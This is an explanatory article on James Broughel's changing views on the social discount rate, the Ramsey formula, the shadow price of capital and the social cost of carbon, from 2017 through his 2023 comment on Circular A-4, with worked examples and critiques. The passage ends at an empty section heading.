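# James Broughel on discount rates, long-run growth and the far future

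## Before 2018: the standard methods and Broughel's first proposal

James Broughel is an American economist who studies regulation and cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's gains and costs in dollars. He earned a doctorate at George Mason University, worked at its Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, and then became a senior fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington group that campaigns for lighter regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute now describes that post in the past tense, and the America First Policy Institute's staff page lists him as a senior advisor on fiscal and regulatory analysis.

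Since 2017 Broughel has written repeatedly about the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which an analyst marks down future benefits and costs to society. He put it at about 7 percent in January 2017 and at zero in November 2018. He later argued that choosing the rate is an ethical decision.

### Present value and the Ramsey formula

A discount rate converts a future amount into a present value, the amount today that an analyst treats as its equal. A dollar in a bank at 3 percent grows to $1.03 in a year, so at that rate $1.03 next year has a present value of $1. Prest (2020), in *Discounting 101*, gives the general formula, where FV is the future value, r the discount rate and t the number of years:

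PV = FV / (1 + r)^t

Because t is an exponent, small changes in r matter enormously over long periods. Broughel (2020), in *The Social Discount Rate*, a primer for policymakers, worked out the present value of 10,000 lives saved a hundred years from now. They count as 10,000 lives at a rate of zero, 3,697 at 1 percent, 520 at 3 percent, 12 at 7 percent and a single life at 10 percent. (These figures come from the primer's table. Its text has 198 lives at 3 percent, which is a slip; 198 is what 4 percent would give.)

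Some scholars, including the economist Kip Viscusi, reply that analysts discount only the money people would pay to reduce a risk, not the lives themselves. Broughel disagrees, arguing that dollars in a cost-benefit analysis are a unit of measurement, and that putting a price on a life does not turn it into something anyone can invest.

Economists either read the rate off market interest rates or derive it from ethical judgments, and Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, find that neither approach escapes criticism. Those who start from ethics mostly use a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of saving in 1928:

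discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is pure time preference, which means giving well-being less weight only because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The term η is aversion to inequality, or how quickly an extra dollar loses value as its recipient gets richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar counts half as much for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it counts a quarter as much.

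The formula is derived from the weight that a dollar of consumption should carry in year t. Pure time preference shrinks the weight by a factor of e^(−δt). People will by then consume e^(gt) times as much as they do now, which shrinks the weight by a further factor of e^(−ηgt). Together, the two factors make the weight fall at the yearly rate δ + ηg. With δ at 1 percent, η at 1.5 and growth at 2 percent, the discount rate is 4 percent. Someone who finds pure time preference indefensible and sets δ to zero still gets 3 percent, because later people will be richer. A rate of zero in a growing economy requires dropping the ηg term as well.

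### Two ways to count lost investment

In a textbook economy without taxes, the same interest rate would apply to investment and consumption. When there are taxes, a business has to earn enough on a project to pay them and still cover its borrowing. This keeps the investment rate of interest (the yearly return that an extra unit of capital earns for society) above the consumption rate of interest (the rate at which people trade present for future consumption), and businesses pass up some investments that would be worthwhile for society as a whole. A government project that draws a dollar out of investment therefore costs society more than one that draws a dollar out of consumption. Economists disagree about where in the calculation to include that extra cost.

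The opportunity-cost method accounts for displaced investment in the discount rate. The analyst estimates how much of a project's funding would otherwise have gone to investment and how much to consumption, averages the investment and consumption interest rates in those proportions, and discounts every benefit and cost at the result. Burgess (2018), who defends this method and adds a term for money from abroad, arrives at about 7 percent for the United States. The rate measures what the resources would have earned if the government had left them alone. A project with positive net benefits at this rate is Kaldor-Hicks efficient, meaning that the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do.

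Supporters of the time-preference method adjust the dollars instead. They multiply each dollar of displaced investment by the shadow price of capital, which is the present value of the consumption that the dollar would have yielded. Every entry is then an amount of consumption, and only the consumption rate measures how society trades consumption now against consumption later. Moore and Vining (2018), in *The Social Rate of Time Preference and the Social Discount Rate*, prefer this method and recommend 3.5 percent for American projects whose effects fall within a generation. Burgess objects that analysts who use the lower rate must either stop requiring that projects improve efficiency or assume a government that balances its budget every year, cannot pay down debt, and raises its money from a consumption tax that distorts nothing.

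How far apart the methods lie depends on the horizon. Suppose a rule costs $100 now and pays off once, in consumption, fifty years later. Let capital earn 7 percent, let its owners spend the whole return each year, and set the consumption rate at 3 percent. A dollar of capital then yields seven cents of consumption a year for ever, worth about $2.33 today. To break even, the rule has to pay off as follows:

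| What the $100 displaces | Opportunity-cost method | Time-preference method |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption only | $438 (at 3 percent) | $438 |
| Half consumption, half investment | $1,147 (at 5 percent) | $731 |
| Investment only | $2,946 (at 7 percent) | $1,023 |

A higher discount rate reduces the value of a future payoff again with each year of delay, while the shadow price raises the cost only once. For the half-and-half rule, the time-preference method therefore becomes the stricter of the two if the payoff comes sooner than about 27 years. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that owners spend their returns. If they reinvested everything for fifty years and only then spent it, the $100 of capital would have grown to $2,946, and 7 percent would be the right rate for a rule that displaced only investment.

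The US Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, asked agencies to report results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent in Circular A-4, its 2003 guidance on analysing regulations. The 7 percent rate was its estimate of the average before-tax return to private capital, for rules that mainly displace or alter the use of capital. The 3 percent rate was a social rate of time preference, for rules that mainly affect private consumption, for instance by raising prices. Most rules affect both capital and consumption in unknown proportions, so the office used the two rates as bounds.

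Li and Pizer (2018), in *The Discount Rate for Public Policy over the Distant Future*, report that earlier work had justified those bounds only in limited cases where the benefits go directly to consumers. The example above shows how the upper bound can fail over a long horizon even when consumers get the benefits. Under its assumptions, the break-even payoff is between $438 and $1,023, depending on what the rule displaces, but an agency using 7 percent would require $2,946.

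### Whether the date should count

This arithmetic doesn't settle whether people should count for less because they live later. Ramsey called counting them for less "ethically indefensible". The British philosopher Derek Parfit took up the question in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), with nuclear power in mind. He observed that present choices can cause accidental deaths from escaped radiation among people not yet born, and that it had become common to believe policymakers may care less about such effects the more remote they are.

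Parfit attacked that belief again with Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason, in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They pointed out that at any positive rate, a small pleasure long enough ago outweighs a death now, so it could be right for someone to die of cancer today because Cleopatra had wanted a second helping of dessert. They accepted that later people may be richer, that forecasts may fail and that capital earns a return. But these are separate facts that an analyst can account for directly, and none of them grows at a fixed percentage each year.

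Cowen (2007) wrote in *Caring about the Distant Future* that at a zero discount rate the future counts for as much as the present. He had argued in 2004 that the main implication is that governments should adopt policies that make the economy grow fast, though the idea of a zero rate tends to appeal to advocates of more public spending.

The law professor Eric Posner took the opposing view in *Agencies Should Ignore Distant-Future Generations* (2007). He saw cost-benefit analysis as a tool for serving the people a government answers to, so he thought agencies should leave out distant generations except where living people care about them. This view is about a regulator's job, so someone could hold it and still agree with Parfit that a death in 2300 is as bad as a death now.

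Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, raised an objection that is harder to dismiss. If all generations count equally, and capital invested today benefits every one of them, the present generation seems obliged to save an extreme share of its income. The Ramsey formula gives a rough estimate of that share. In the simplest growth model, growth equals the share of income saved, s, times the return on capital, r. If δ is zero, the formula becomes r = η × s × r, so s = 1/η. If η is 1.5, people should save two-thirds of their income, whereas most countries save about a quarter. Arrow concluded in 1999 that no one can be morally required to save this much, and that people may give their own generation some extra weight.

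A higher η makes the result less extreme. Cowen and Parfit gave a more direct answer, that if the problem is excessive sacrifice, we should limit the sacrifice itself, because a discount rate also reduces the weight given to grave harms to later people. The argument continues. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, notes that moral philosophers broadly agree on a δ of zero, but suggests that they may have neglected agent-relative reasons, such as those parents have to favour their own children.

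### The 2017 proposal

In his 2017 working paper, *The Social Discount Rate: A Baseline Approach*, Broughel sided with Parfit and Cowen on the ethics and with the opportunity-cost camp on the method. Much of his case against the Ramsey formula rests on the internal rules of cost-benefit analysis. Analysts are supposed to value a benefit at what its recipients would pay for it. Discounting for impatience breaks that rule, because a benefit that arrives in 2100 will be immediate for the people who receive it.

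Broughel also rejects the growth term. An analyst who discounts a dollar because its future owner will be rich is applying distributional weights, which most analysts refuse to do between rich and poor people alive today. On this view, consistency requires an η of zero, and if the distribution between generations matters, officials should see the undiscounted flows in a separate table and judge for themselves. Broughel concedes that the formula makes sense for anyone willing to treat society as a single planner with its own aversion to inequality, but he adds that such a person might as well drop cost-benefit analysis and maximise a social welfare function. His point about consistency is fair, but it will not persuade economists who would weight dollars by income in both cases.

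Broughel also rejected discount rates that decline over time. The economist Martin Weitzman had surveyed more than 2,100 fellow economists, whose answers ranged from below zero to above 20 percent, with a mean of about 4. He proposed averaging the discount factors those rates imply, 1/(1 + r)^t, instead of the rates themselves. Low rates then dominate over long periods. In an example of Prest's, an even chance of 1 or 7 percent over 200 years is equivalent to a single rate of 1.35 percent, far below the midpoint of 4. Broughel objected that nobody can say whom to survey, and asked whether a government should cancel projects it had just begun if the answer was 3 percent one year and 7 the next.

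Broughel instead based discounting on the time value of money. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in ten years because its owner can invest it in the meantime, and that holds even if nobody is impatient. On this view, discounting compares a project with a baseline in which the resources stay in private hands and go to their likely use, which need not be the best one. People would have invested some of the money, and those returns compound. They would have consumed the rest, and consumption does not compound, so Broughel saw no reason to discount it.

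For the numbers he borrowed a formula from the economists Arnold Harberger and Glenn Jenkins:

social discount rate = f₁ × r + f₂ × ρ + f₃ × MCFF

The weights are the shares of funding that come from displaced investment (f₁), displaced consumption (f₂) and foreign lenders (f₃), and MCFF is the marginal cost of foreign funds. Harberger and Jenkins put r at 8.6 to 10.8 percent, MCFF at 6 percent, f₁ at 0.5 to 0.6 and f₃ at 0.3. Broughel kept those values and set ρ to zero. This gives a rate between 0.5 × 8.6 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.1 percent and 0.6 × 10.8 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.3 percent, so he judged the government's existing 7 percent reasonable. He suggested a range from zero, for a project that displaces only consumption, to 10 or 11 percent, for one that displaces only domestic investment. In its summary of *The Social Discount Rate*, the Mercatus Center adds that the Office of Management and Budget should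 enforce the 7 percent rate better, because agencies had begun to use other rates for long-term projects.

Broughel calls ρ the pure rate of time preference, but in this formula it stands for the whole consumption rate of interest, which Harberger and Jenkins estimated at 6.0 to 8.1 percent. Setting it to zero is a large ethical step, but it lowers the discount rate by about one percentage point because displaced consumption supplies only 10 to 20 percent of the funding. The return on capital matters far more. If the government's own 7 percent replaces Harberger and Jenkins's estimates of that return, the same weights give a discount rate of 5.3 to 6.0 percent.

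A deeper difficulty is that the analyst applies the resulting rate to every benefit, including consumption, which the framework was supposed to leave undiscounted for its date. At 7 percent, those 10,000 lives a century away count as only 12 today. Broughel saw the problem and answered that present value only ranks a project against the baseline, so nobody should read it as a claim that later lives matter less. This answer works if the private money would have compounded for a hundred years and the proceeds could then have bought the same kind of good. Those conditions may hold closely enough for machines and factories, but a saved life earns no interest. By November 2018 Broughel was making much the same complaint in *The Unsettled Matter of Discounting the Future*, writing that the opportunity-cost method "assumes all benefits are just like cash".

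## 2018 to 2020: the case for a zero social discount rate

Broughel used a hypothetical project to make that complaint. The government spends $1 billion today. Thirty years later, the project prevents 100 deaths and yields $2 billion in cash from businesses that would not have existed if those people had died. At $20 million a life, preventing the deaths is worth another $2 billion. Whether the project looks worthwhile depends on which standard method the analyst uses.

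### One project, two verdicts

Suppose half the money would otherwise have gone into investment and half into consumption. An analyst using the opportunity-cost method averages 7 percent and 3 percent to get 5 percent. At that rate, the lives and the cash are each worth $463 million today. The total of $926 million is less than the $1 billion cost, so the project fails.

For the time-preference method, Broughel took a 7 percent return on capital and a 3.5 percent consumption rate of interest. If owners spend all their returns, the shadow price of capital is 0.07/0.035 = 2, so a dollar of investment counts as two dollars of consumption. The cost becomes 2 × $500 million + $500 million = $1.5 billion. Broughel assumed that people would invest half of the cash, which makes the cash worth $3 billion. Adding the lives gives $5 billion in year 30, or $1.8 billion today, so the project passes. It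 passes because of the lower discount rate. The shadow price counts against it, since it raises the cost by half and the benefits by only a quarter.

Broughel thought both methods were wrong. The opportunity-cost method gives $2 billion of lives and $2 billion of cash the same present value, but whoever holds the cash could invest it and later buy more than $2 billion of health care, which nobody can do with a saved life. Broughel agreed with the economist Martin Feldstein, who had argued in 1972 that analysts need a shadow price to account for this difference.

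He therefore kept the shadow price from the time-preference method but objected to the discounting that follows. He had argued in 2017 that discounting consumption because later people will be richer is a form of distributional weighting. He also doubted that a formula could represent the preferences of a whole society. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a few mild conditions at once, including that no single person dictates the result.

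### The undiscounted sum

Broughel proposed that analysts maximise this welfare function, where C is society's consumption in a given year:

SW = U(C₀) + U(C₁) + U(C₂) + …, with U(C) = C

This is the Ramsey approach with δ and η both set to zero, so the consumption rate of interest is zero however fast the economy grows. A dollar of consumption counts the same regardless of who receives it or when.

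Broughel made two claims for the function, one of which was that it is fair across generations. In *Discounting the Future*, a March 2019 episode of the podcast Macro Musings, he told the host, economist David Beckworth, that people get equal weight "whether they're alive or whether they haven't been born yet". In an essay for The Regulatory Review, *Make Benefit-Cost Analysis Meaningful* (2019), he asked why a dollar of consumption for John today should count for more than a dollar for Sally next year, when analysts would weight the two equally if both arrived today. He argued that people may be impatient about their own lives, but that it is a fallacy to attribute their impatience to society.

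Broughel's other claim is about efficiency. He argued that a weighted total cannot show whether a project passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Since any positive consumption discount rate is a set of weights, he concluded that only a zero rate measures efficiency. A project that passes the test would then also raise social welfare.

The efficiency claim is harder to defend. A project that costs some people $100 of consumption today and gives others $150 of consumption in 30 years passes at a zero rate, because its undiscounted sum is positive. But the winners could not compensate the losers. Someone would have to borrow $100 now to do so, and at 3 percent interest the winners would owe $243 by the time their $150 arrived. Burgess and Zerbe (2013), in *The most appropriate discount rate*, hold that the opportunity-cost rate is what ensures that worthy projects pass the compensation test.

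On the podcast, Broughel likened Kaldor-Hicks analysis to counting apples and letting someone else decide who should have them. The analogy works when the apples are all available on the same day. But an apple today and an apple in 30 years have different prices, so adding them one for one is a judgment about fairness and needs to be defended as one.

### Infinite capital and the 4 percent hurdle

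Dropping the discount rate creates a mathematical problem, because some of the returns on capital go back into capital. If owners reinvest a fraction f of their returns each year, Broughel gives the shadow price of capital as the following sum over all future years t:

shadow price = Σ (1 − f) × ROI × (1 + f × ROI)^t / (1 + ρ)^t

A dollar of capital earns ROI each year. Its owners spend the share 1 − f of this return and reinvest the rest, so the capital grows at f × ROI, the reinvestment growth rate. The numerator is therefore the consumption that the dollar yields in year t, and the denominator discounts it at ρ, the consumption rate of interest.

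Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + f × ROI)/(1 + ρ). The terms shrink, and the sum is finite, only if ρ is greater than f × ROI. If the first return arrives after a year, the sum is (1 − f) × ROI/(ρ − f × ROI). At a 7 percent return and a 3.5 percent consumption rate, the sum is 2 when owners reinvest nothing, 3 when they reinvest a quarter, 6 when they reinvest 40 percent, and infinite when they reinvest half.

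At a zero rate, any reinvestment makes the shadow price infinite. The $1 billion cost then has infinite value because it displaces some investment, and the cash has infinite value too. Broughel, citing Cowen, responded by comparing how fast the two sides grow. A project's benefits have to grow faster than the consumption the displaced capital would have yielded, so f × ROI becomes a hurdle rate. He told Macro Musings that the opportunity-cost school is really thinking of this growth rate when it talks about a discount rate.

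Broughel suggested a hurdle of 4 percent, while admitting "significant uncertainty" about it. With a 7 percent return, a 4 percent hurdle implies that owners reinvest about 57 percent of what they earn. He thought 7 percent might be justified for some projects because they are uncertain and hard for governments to reverse.

To make this practical, he also assumed that all capital grows at the same rate in the long run and that investment makes up the same share of the cash a project yields as of its cost. Analysts then need only discount the cash at 4 percent. The project's $2 billion is worth $617 million today, less than the $1 billion cost, so the project fails. Broughel called this a financial discount rate because it applies only to money.

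The shortcut works because the $500 million of displaced investment would have grown to $1.62 billion by year 30, when the project puts only $1 billion back into investment. Both sums grow at 4 percent from then on, so the project's sum always remains smaller.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal shares. If people still invest half the cash but less than about 31 percent of the project's funding comes out of investment, the project adds to the capital stock in year 30 and passes. If the funding comes entirely out of consumption, the project has a finite cost and an infinite benefit.

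The shadow price of capital can be infinite at positive discount rates as well as at zero. If the capital stock grows at 4 percent through reinvestment, the shadow price is infinite at a discount rate of 3.5 percent. The earlier figure of 2 assumed that owners reinvest nothing. Economists who use a positive rate therefore also need to know how much of the returns owners reinvest.

### What happens to the hundred lives

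The lives do not change this result. They count at their full $2 billion, because they are consumption and the discount rate on consumption is zero, but a finite amount cannot offset an infinite loss. An analyst who simply added them to the $617 million would get $2.6 billion of benefits against $1 billion of costs, and the project would pass.

When undiscounted consumption is added up over time, the project's losses eventually exceed its gains, including the value of the lives it saves. With a 7 percent return and 4 percent growth, the project is about $1.7 billion ahead by year 30, mainly because of the lives saved. In the following year, the missing capital reduces people's consumption by about $19 million, and that loss grows by 4 percent a year. The cumulative losses overtake the gains about 69 years after the government spends the money. If the project saved 100,000 people instead of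 100, this would take about 243 years.

It is hard to see this as respect for future people in general, because the method allows some of them to die in year 30 so that others can consume more from year 69 onwards. Parfit and Cowen used the example of Cleopatra's dessert to criticise positive rates. But with a zero rate and capital that compounds for ever, a small investment can outweigh any number of deaths.

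In 2007, Cowen had noticed a related danger that the present can count for nothing over an infinite horizon, which he called a "dictatorship of the future". His rule was looser than Broughel's. He would prefer one path to another if it stayed ahead for long enough, perhaps fifty or two hundred years, and he allowed human rights to limit the pursuit of growth. In a 2019 essay for Cato Unbound, he said the weakest point of his argument was the fear that progress may be temporary. Temporary progress would also be a problem for Broughel's hurdle rate, because a permanent loss of capital requires growth that never ends.

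Broughel conceded in a footnote that the wait for benefits to overtake costs "may seem excessive". On Macro Musings he said that cost-benefit analysis should be one input into a decision, alongside equity, fairness and human rights. So an official could approve the project for the sake of the lives. But cost-benefit analysis of health and safety rules exists largely to weigh lives against money, and the official would have to make that comparison without it.

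### How much to save, and for whom

Arrow's objection about extreme saving is especially strong against the undiscounted sum. In *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, Rendall describes the limiting case, which Tjalling Koopmans called the paradox of the "indefinitely postponed splurge", in which people could never use their resources because they could always do more good by reinvesting them. Linear utility (η = 0) leads to this paradox because a postponed dollar always becomes more than a dollar, so nothing limits saving.

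Broughel compared his function to the golden rule of growth theory, which identifies the level of saving that gives the highest sustainable consumption. In standard models that level is limited because each extra unit of capital adds less output than the last. The economist Pavel Potužák points out that endless saving would eventually drive down the return on capital. A fixed 7 percent return is a fair assumption for one project, which is too small to change the return, but a poor one for a principle that governments would apply to all their policies. Broughel accepted at least part of the implication, writing in *The Mighty Waves of Regulatory Reform* (2019) that maximising wealth would mean putting capital accumulation and growth "above all other considerations".

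Another, more familiar objection to linear utility is that a dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. If later generations are richer, a rule that treats all dollars alike will require poorer people to save for richer ones. Broughel replied that economists cannot compare the utility of different people, using the example of a dollar going to Ebenezer Scrooge or to a Buddhist monk. In *Equity or Efficiency?* (2019), he added that welfare cannot be measured directly, so any set of weights is arbitrary. He wanted analysts to report unweighted benefits and costs for each period and leave fairness to elected officials.

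That is a reasonable division of labour, but it doesn't make equal weights neutral. If nobody can compare utilities, nobody knows that a dollar gives everyone the same utility, as U(C) = C implies. Broughel acknowledged that his choice of function was normative, like the standard Ramsey one. He is right that Scrooge might value a dollar more than a monk would, but policy deals with millions of people, and on average a dollar probably means more to those who are short of food or medicine. Cowen's 2007 article offered a way to recognise this without discounting for time, by giving explicit weights to rich and poor, whenever they live.

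### The other papers in the symposium

Broughel's paper appeared in a Mercatus symposium with two others. Neither discusses his proposal, but both give reasons to reject it. Moore and Vining say that setting δ and η to zero means being indifferent to inequality over time, and they think society does care about it. They put η at 1.35, based on the American tax system and other evidence. With δ at 1 percent and growth at 2 percent, the formula gives a discount rate of 3.7 percent, which they round to 3.5. They would let the rate decline for effects more than about fifty years away, because growth is uncertain and its shocks accumulate.

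They also dispute how much investment governments displace. They argue that most projects are paid for with taxes, which fall mainly on consumption, so analysts will rarely need a shadow price. When one is needed, they recommend a value of about 2 for the United States. If they are right, much of the infinite cost in Broughel's example disappears, and projects like it would often pass at a zero rate.

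Other economists are closer to Moore and Vining than to Broughel. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed experts on long-term discounting for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018) and found that more than three-quarters would accept the median recommendation of 2 percent. That rate is fairly close to zero, but the experts put η at 1.35 on average, and Broughel's case requires it to be zero.

Burgess (2018), in *The Appropriate Measure of the Social Discount Rate*, objects to low rates. He imagines a project that costs $50 million and yields $1 billion in 50 years. At a 2 percent discount rate, its net present value is about $320 million. But if the government used the $50 million to pay down its debt, and the money earned 7 percent, people 50 years from now would have $1.47 billion instead. The project would pass Broughel's 4 percent hurdle, provided the benefit is cash, because $50 million growing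 at 4 percent reaches only about $355 million. The two results differ because Burgess compounds the whole return, while Broughel assumes that people spend part of it along the way.

Burgess concedes that his method's benchmark is benefits that are "just like cash". For health and similar benefits, which people consume as soon as they receive them, he would let analysts discount benefits at the consumption rate and costs at the opportunity-cost rate. They would first scale up the costs to reflect the burden of raising taxes. This is close to what Broughel recommended two years later.

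### The 2020 primer

By June 2020 Broughel was using "social discount rate" for the consumption rate of interest alone. In his primer for policymakers, he did not insist that the rate be zero. He wrote that living people are impatient, so there may be a case for discounting consumption within a lifetime or a generation. But "no one is impatiently waiting to be born", so impatience cannot justify discounting across generations. How much weight later consumption deserves is mostly an ethical question.

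The primer's main practical advice is that analysts should count changes in investment and consumption separately and apply a different rate to each. The National Academies of Sciences had said in 2017 that consistency requires a single rate for all benefits and costs in the same year. Broughel sided instead with the economist Liqun Liu, who held that two rates are appropriate because investment earns a return and consumption does not.

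Broughel also rejected the idea that the return on capital could justify discounting consumption. He argued that deriving the discount rate from that return is circular, because how much people discount the future affects how much they save, and their saving helps determine what capital earns. This is an argument against treating the return as an ethical reason to care less about later people. Analysts can still use the return to measure what a project displaces, as Broughel wanted them to.

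Broughel was less opposed to declining discount rates than he had been in 2017. He now found the argument from averaging discount factors fairly compelling, though partly normative. But he noted that if the analyst averages future values instead of present values, the rate rises over time instead of falling. If the rate is equally likely to be 3 or 7 percent over a century, averaging future values gives an equivalent single rate of 6.3 percent, compared with 3.7 percent from averaging present values. Choosing between the two methods requires further assumptions about society's attitude to risk.

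Broughel ended the primer by disputing the common belief that a low discount rate favours regulation. He argued that the costs of regulation, like its benefits, can last for generations, because the investment a rule displaces would have kept earning returns. Lowering the consumption discount rate raises the value of a rule's later benefits, but it also raises the shadow price of the capital the rule displaces. When Beckworth asked on Macro Musings whether a zero rate would mean tighter regulation, Broughel said it could, but declined to take a position on climate policy.

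The effect of lowering the consumption discount rate depends on what the rule displaces and how low the rate goes. In the earlier example of a fifty-year rule that displaces $100 of investment, with owners spending every return, lowering the rate from 3 to 2 percent reduces the break-even payoff from $1,023 to $942. At 1 percent the break-even payoff rises to $1,151, and it grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. If a rule displaces only consumption, a lower rate always makes the test easier to pass.

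## 2020 to 2026: investment, carbon and federal guidance

From 2020 Broughel pressed these ideas on federal agencies, mostly through public comments on their proposals. In February 2020 he wrote to the Office of Management and Budget about the executive order under which President Trump had limited the total cost of new rules. The office's yearly statements under that order counted only financial costs and savings. In *Accounting for the Opportunity Cost of Capital in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2020), Broughel called the statements a potential improvement on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He still held that an analysis of Kaldor-Hicks efficiency requires a social discount rate of zero. At that rate, effects on investment determine the result, so officials would often not need to put dollar values on goods that nobody trades, such as clean air. He put the reinvestment growth rate at "somewhere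 between 3 and 6 percent or so".

That July, in *Recommendations to Improve Consistency and Transparency in the EPA's Clean Air Act* (2020), he advised the Environmental Protection Agency to drop its commitment to monetise every benefit of its air rules. He wanted the agency to report the number of lives saved separately and without discounting. Officials would see that number, but the efficiency test would depend on investment.

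### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the estimated present value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. In 2021 the Biden administration put it at $51. In *The Interagency Working Group on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, a comment on the report behind that figure, Broughel (2021) objected that the figure depended on value judgments that the government presented as science. As an illustration, not a recommendation, he wrote down a welfare function in which every ton of emissions counts as a $51 benefit, and asked how anyone could know which function was superior without an explanation. The example shows that a welfare function needs a defence, but not that all welfare functions are equally hard to defend.

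Broughel attached a policy brief from April 2021, in which he argued that if the social discount rate is low enough, the social cost of carbon "drops out of the analysis", because displacing even a dollar of investment costs more than any reduction in emissions is worth. In a footnote, he added that this follows from the climate models the government used, which assume that carbon dioxide does not affect economic growth, and that the assumption "could easily turn out not to be true".

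Broughel's commitment to a discount rate of zero was meanwhile weakening. In the September working paper *Rehabilitating the Opportunity Cost of Capital in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, Broughel (2021) called it only "conceivable" that efficiency across generations implies a rate of zero. He suggested dropping the term "social discount rate" because economists use it for both time preference and the return on capital. He also made an exception for catastrophic risks, whose costs might compound as financial returns do, and left that problem open.

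### Where the 5.6 percent comes from

In *A Mortality Risk Analysis for OSHA's COVID-19 Emergency Regulations*, Broughel and Baxter (2022) examined a six-month rule for health care employers that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration expected to prevent 776 deaths. They estimated its net cost at about $2.5 billion after subtracting savings on medical care and lost work. Because poorer people spend less on their own safety, Broughel and Baxter assumed one extra death for every $74.5 million of lost income, a threshold that rises by 1.25 percent a year. Broughel later recommended this threshold to the government.

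On that basis the rule causes about 33 deaths at first. But the authors assume that people would have invested 80 percent of the money at 7 percent and reinvested 80 percent of the returns, so the loss grows at 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 percent a year. The deaths the rule causes overtake the deaths it prevents after 74 years, and after a century it has caused 1,657 more deaths than it has prevented. If people invest and reinvest 60 percent instead, the crossover comes after 108 years. The authors count all lives equally, regardless of when they are saved or lost, so they still use a social discount rate of zero.

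The 7 percent is the long-run average return on shares and real estate. The 80 percent is the weaker number. It comes mainly from research on how much of an extra dollar people spend, but someone who saves 80 cents of a windfall dollar may still spend everything those 80 cents earn each year. In the permanent-income theory that Broughel and Baxter cite, that is roughly why people save a windfall. The research therefore better supports 80 percent as the share of a rule's cost that comes out of investment than as the share of returns that people reinvest for a century. Broughel had already noted in 2021 that a rational owner consumes the whole return in a standard growth model with a tax on capital income, though he expected some reinvestment in practice because real markets are imperfect.

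### The 2023 comment on Circular A-4

In April 2023 the Office of Management and Budget published a draft revision of Circular A-4. The draft replaced the 3 and 7 percent rates of 2003 with a single social discount rate of 1.7 percent, the average inflation-adjusted return on long-term government debt over thirty years. It recommended a shadow price of 1 or 1.2 for displaced investment.

Broughel replied that June in *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*. He accepted that 1.7 percent describes certain interest rates in a certain period, but denied that it measures how much society cares about the future. Children and people not yet born have no influence on bond prices. He wrote that "drawing a number out of a hat" would be an equally defensible way to choose a social rate, and that the office was disguising an ethical choice as a fact by relying on market data. He asked the office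 to drop the 1.7 percent rate.

Broughel now wrote that the very idea of a social discount rate is "arguably" an unnecessary value judgment that hides a rule's true effects. He did not ask for a rate of zero instead. The change is smaller in practice than it sounds. An agency can do without a rate if it reports consumption year by year with no total, but if it adds the years together undiscounted, it is using a rate of zero.

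Broughel agreed with the office that agencies should stop using 7 percent as a social discount rate. But he wanted them to represent displaced investment with an interest rate of 5.6 percent instead of a shadow price of 1 or 1.2. As in his 2018 proposal, the growth rate replaces the shadow price because the shadow price is infinite.

As a check, Broughel suggested an upper bound of 10 to 20 percent, because private firms commonly demand such returns. These figures aren't quite comparable with the 5.6 percent figure, which excludes the part of the return that owners spend. If owners reinvest 80 percent of a 20 percent return, growth is 16 percent.

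Broughel also wanted the return on capital to include its risk premium, the extra return that investors earn for bearing risk. The office's calculation left it out. He argued that the premium is part of what an investment yields, and that it may need to be larger for regulations than for private projects because governments rarely undo regulations. But investors demand a premium because risky assets tend to lose value when people are already worse off. Comparing a return that includes the premium with a discount rate taken from safe government bonds therefore overstates the value of capital to anyone who dislikes risk.

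### Why carbon benefits drop out

Broughel's argument about carbon accepts the 1.7 percent rate in order to show where it leads. A dollar of capital earns seven cents a year. Its owners spend 1.4 cents and reinvest 5.6 cents, so the following year they have 5.6 percent more capital and spend 5.6 percent more. Discounting at 1.7 percent offsets only part of that growth:

discounted consumption in year t = $0.014 × (1.056 / 1.017)^t

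Each year's figure is about 3.8 percent larger than the last, so the sum over all future years has no limit. The social cost of carbon is a finite amount of consumption, so a rule that displaces one dollar of investment costs more than any number of avoided tons is worth. Broughel concluded that agencies using 1.7 percent could generally leave carbon benefits out of the final total, though those benefits might still matter for fairness. By the same logic, a rule that added a dollar to investment would pass no matter how much carbon it released.

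The figures below show the discounted consumption that one displaced dollar would have yielded at different reinvestment shares, assuming a 7 percent return and a 1.7 percent discount rate. They were calculated using the formula in Broughel's comment but are not his own.

| Share of returns reinvested | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over 200 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.40 | $3.40 | $4.00 | $4.20 |
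| 20 percent | $2.60 | $4.90 | $8.50 | $19 |
| 80 percent | $2.00 | $15 | $680 | No limit |

The share of returns that owners reinvest hardly matters over fifty years, but over two centuries it matters more than anything else in the calculation. With a 7 percent return and a 1.7 percent discount rate, the sum becomes infinite if owners reinvest as little as about 24 percent of their returns, because the capital then grows as fast as it is discounted.

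Suppose that avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide is worth $200 today and that a rule displaces $50 of investment for each ton it avoids. With 80 percent reinvestment, the lost consumption overtakes the benefit after about 66 years. If the rule displaced only $1 per ton, that would take about 168 years. Broughel's conclusion can therefore hold over a finite horizon, but only if capital keeps compounding at 5.6 percent for several generations.

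The yearly consumption from a displaced dollar cannot grow faster than the economy forever. If a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the American one, grew at 2 percent a year and the consumption from one displaced dollar grew at 5.6 percent, that consumption would exceed the economy's entire output after about 1,000 years. For a rule that displaced $1 billion, this would take about 420 years.

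If the growth of the displaced capital eventually slowed to the economy's 2 percent, the sum would still be infinite, because 2 percent is more than the 1.7 percent discount rate. But climate damage also tends to grow with the economy, since a richer world has more to lose. If the damage lasted as long as the capital, its sum would also be infinite, and the carbon benefits would no longer be negligible by comparison.

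### Whether displaced capital keeps compounding

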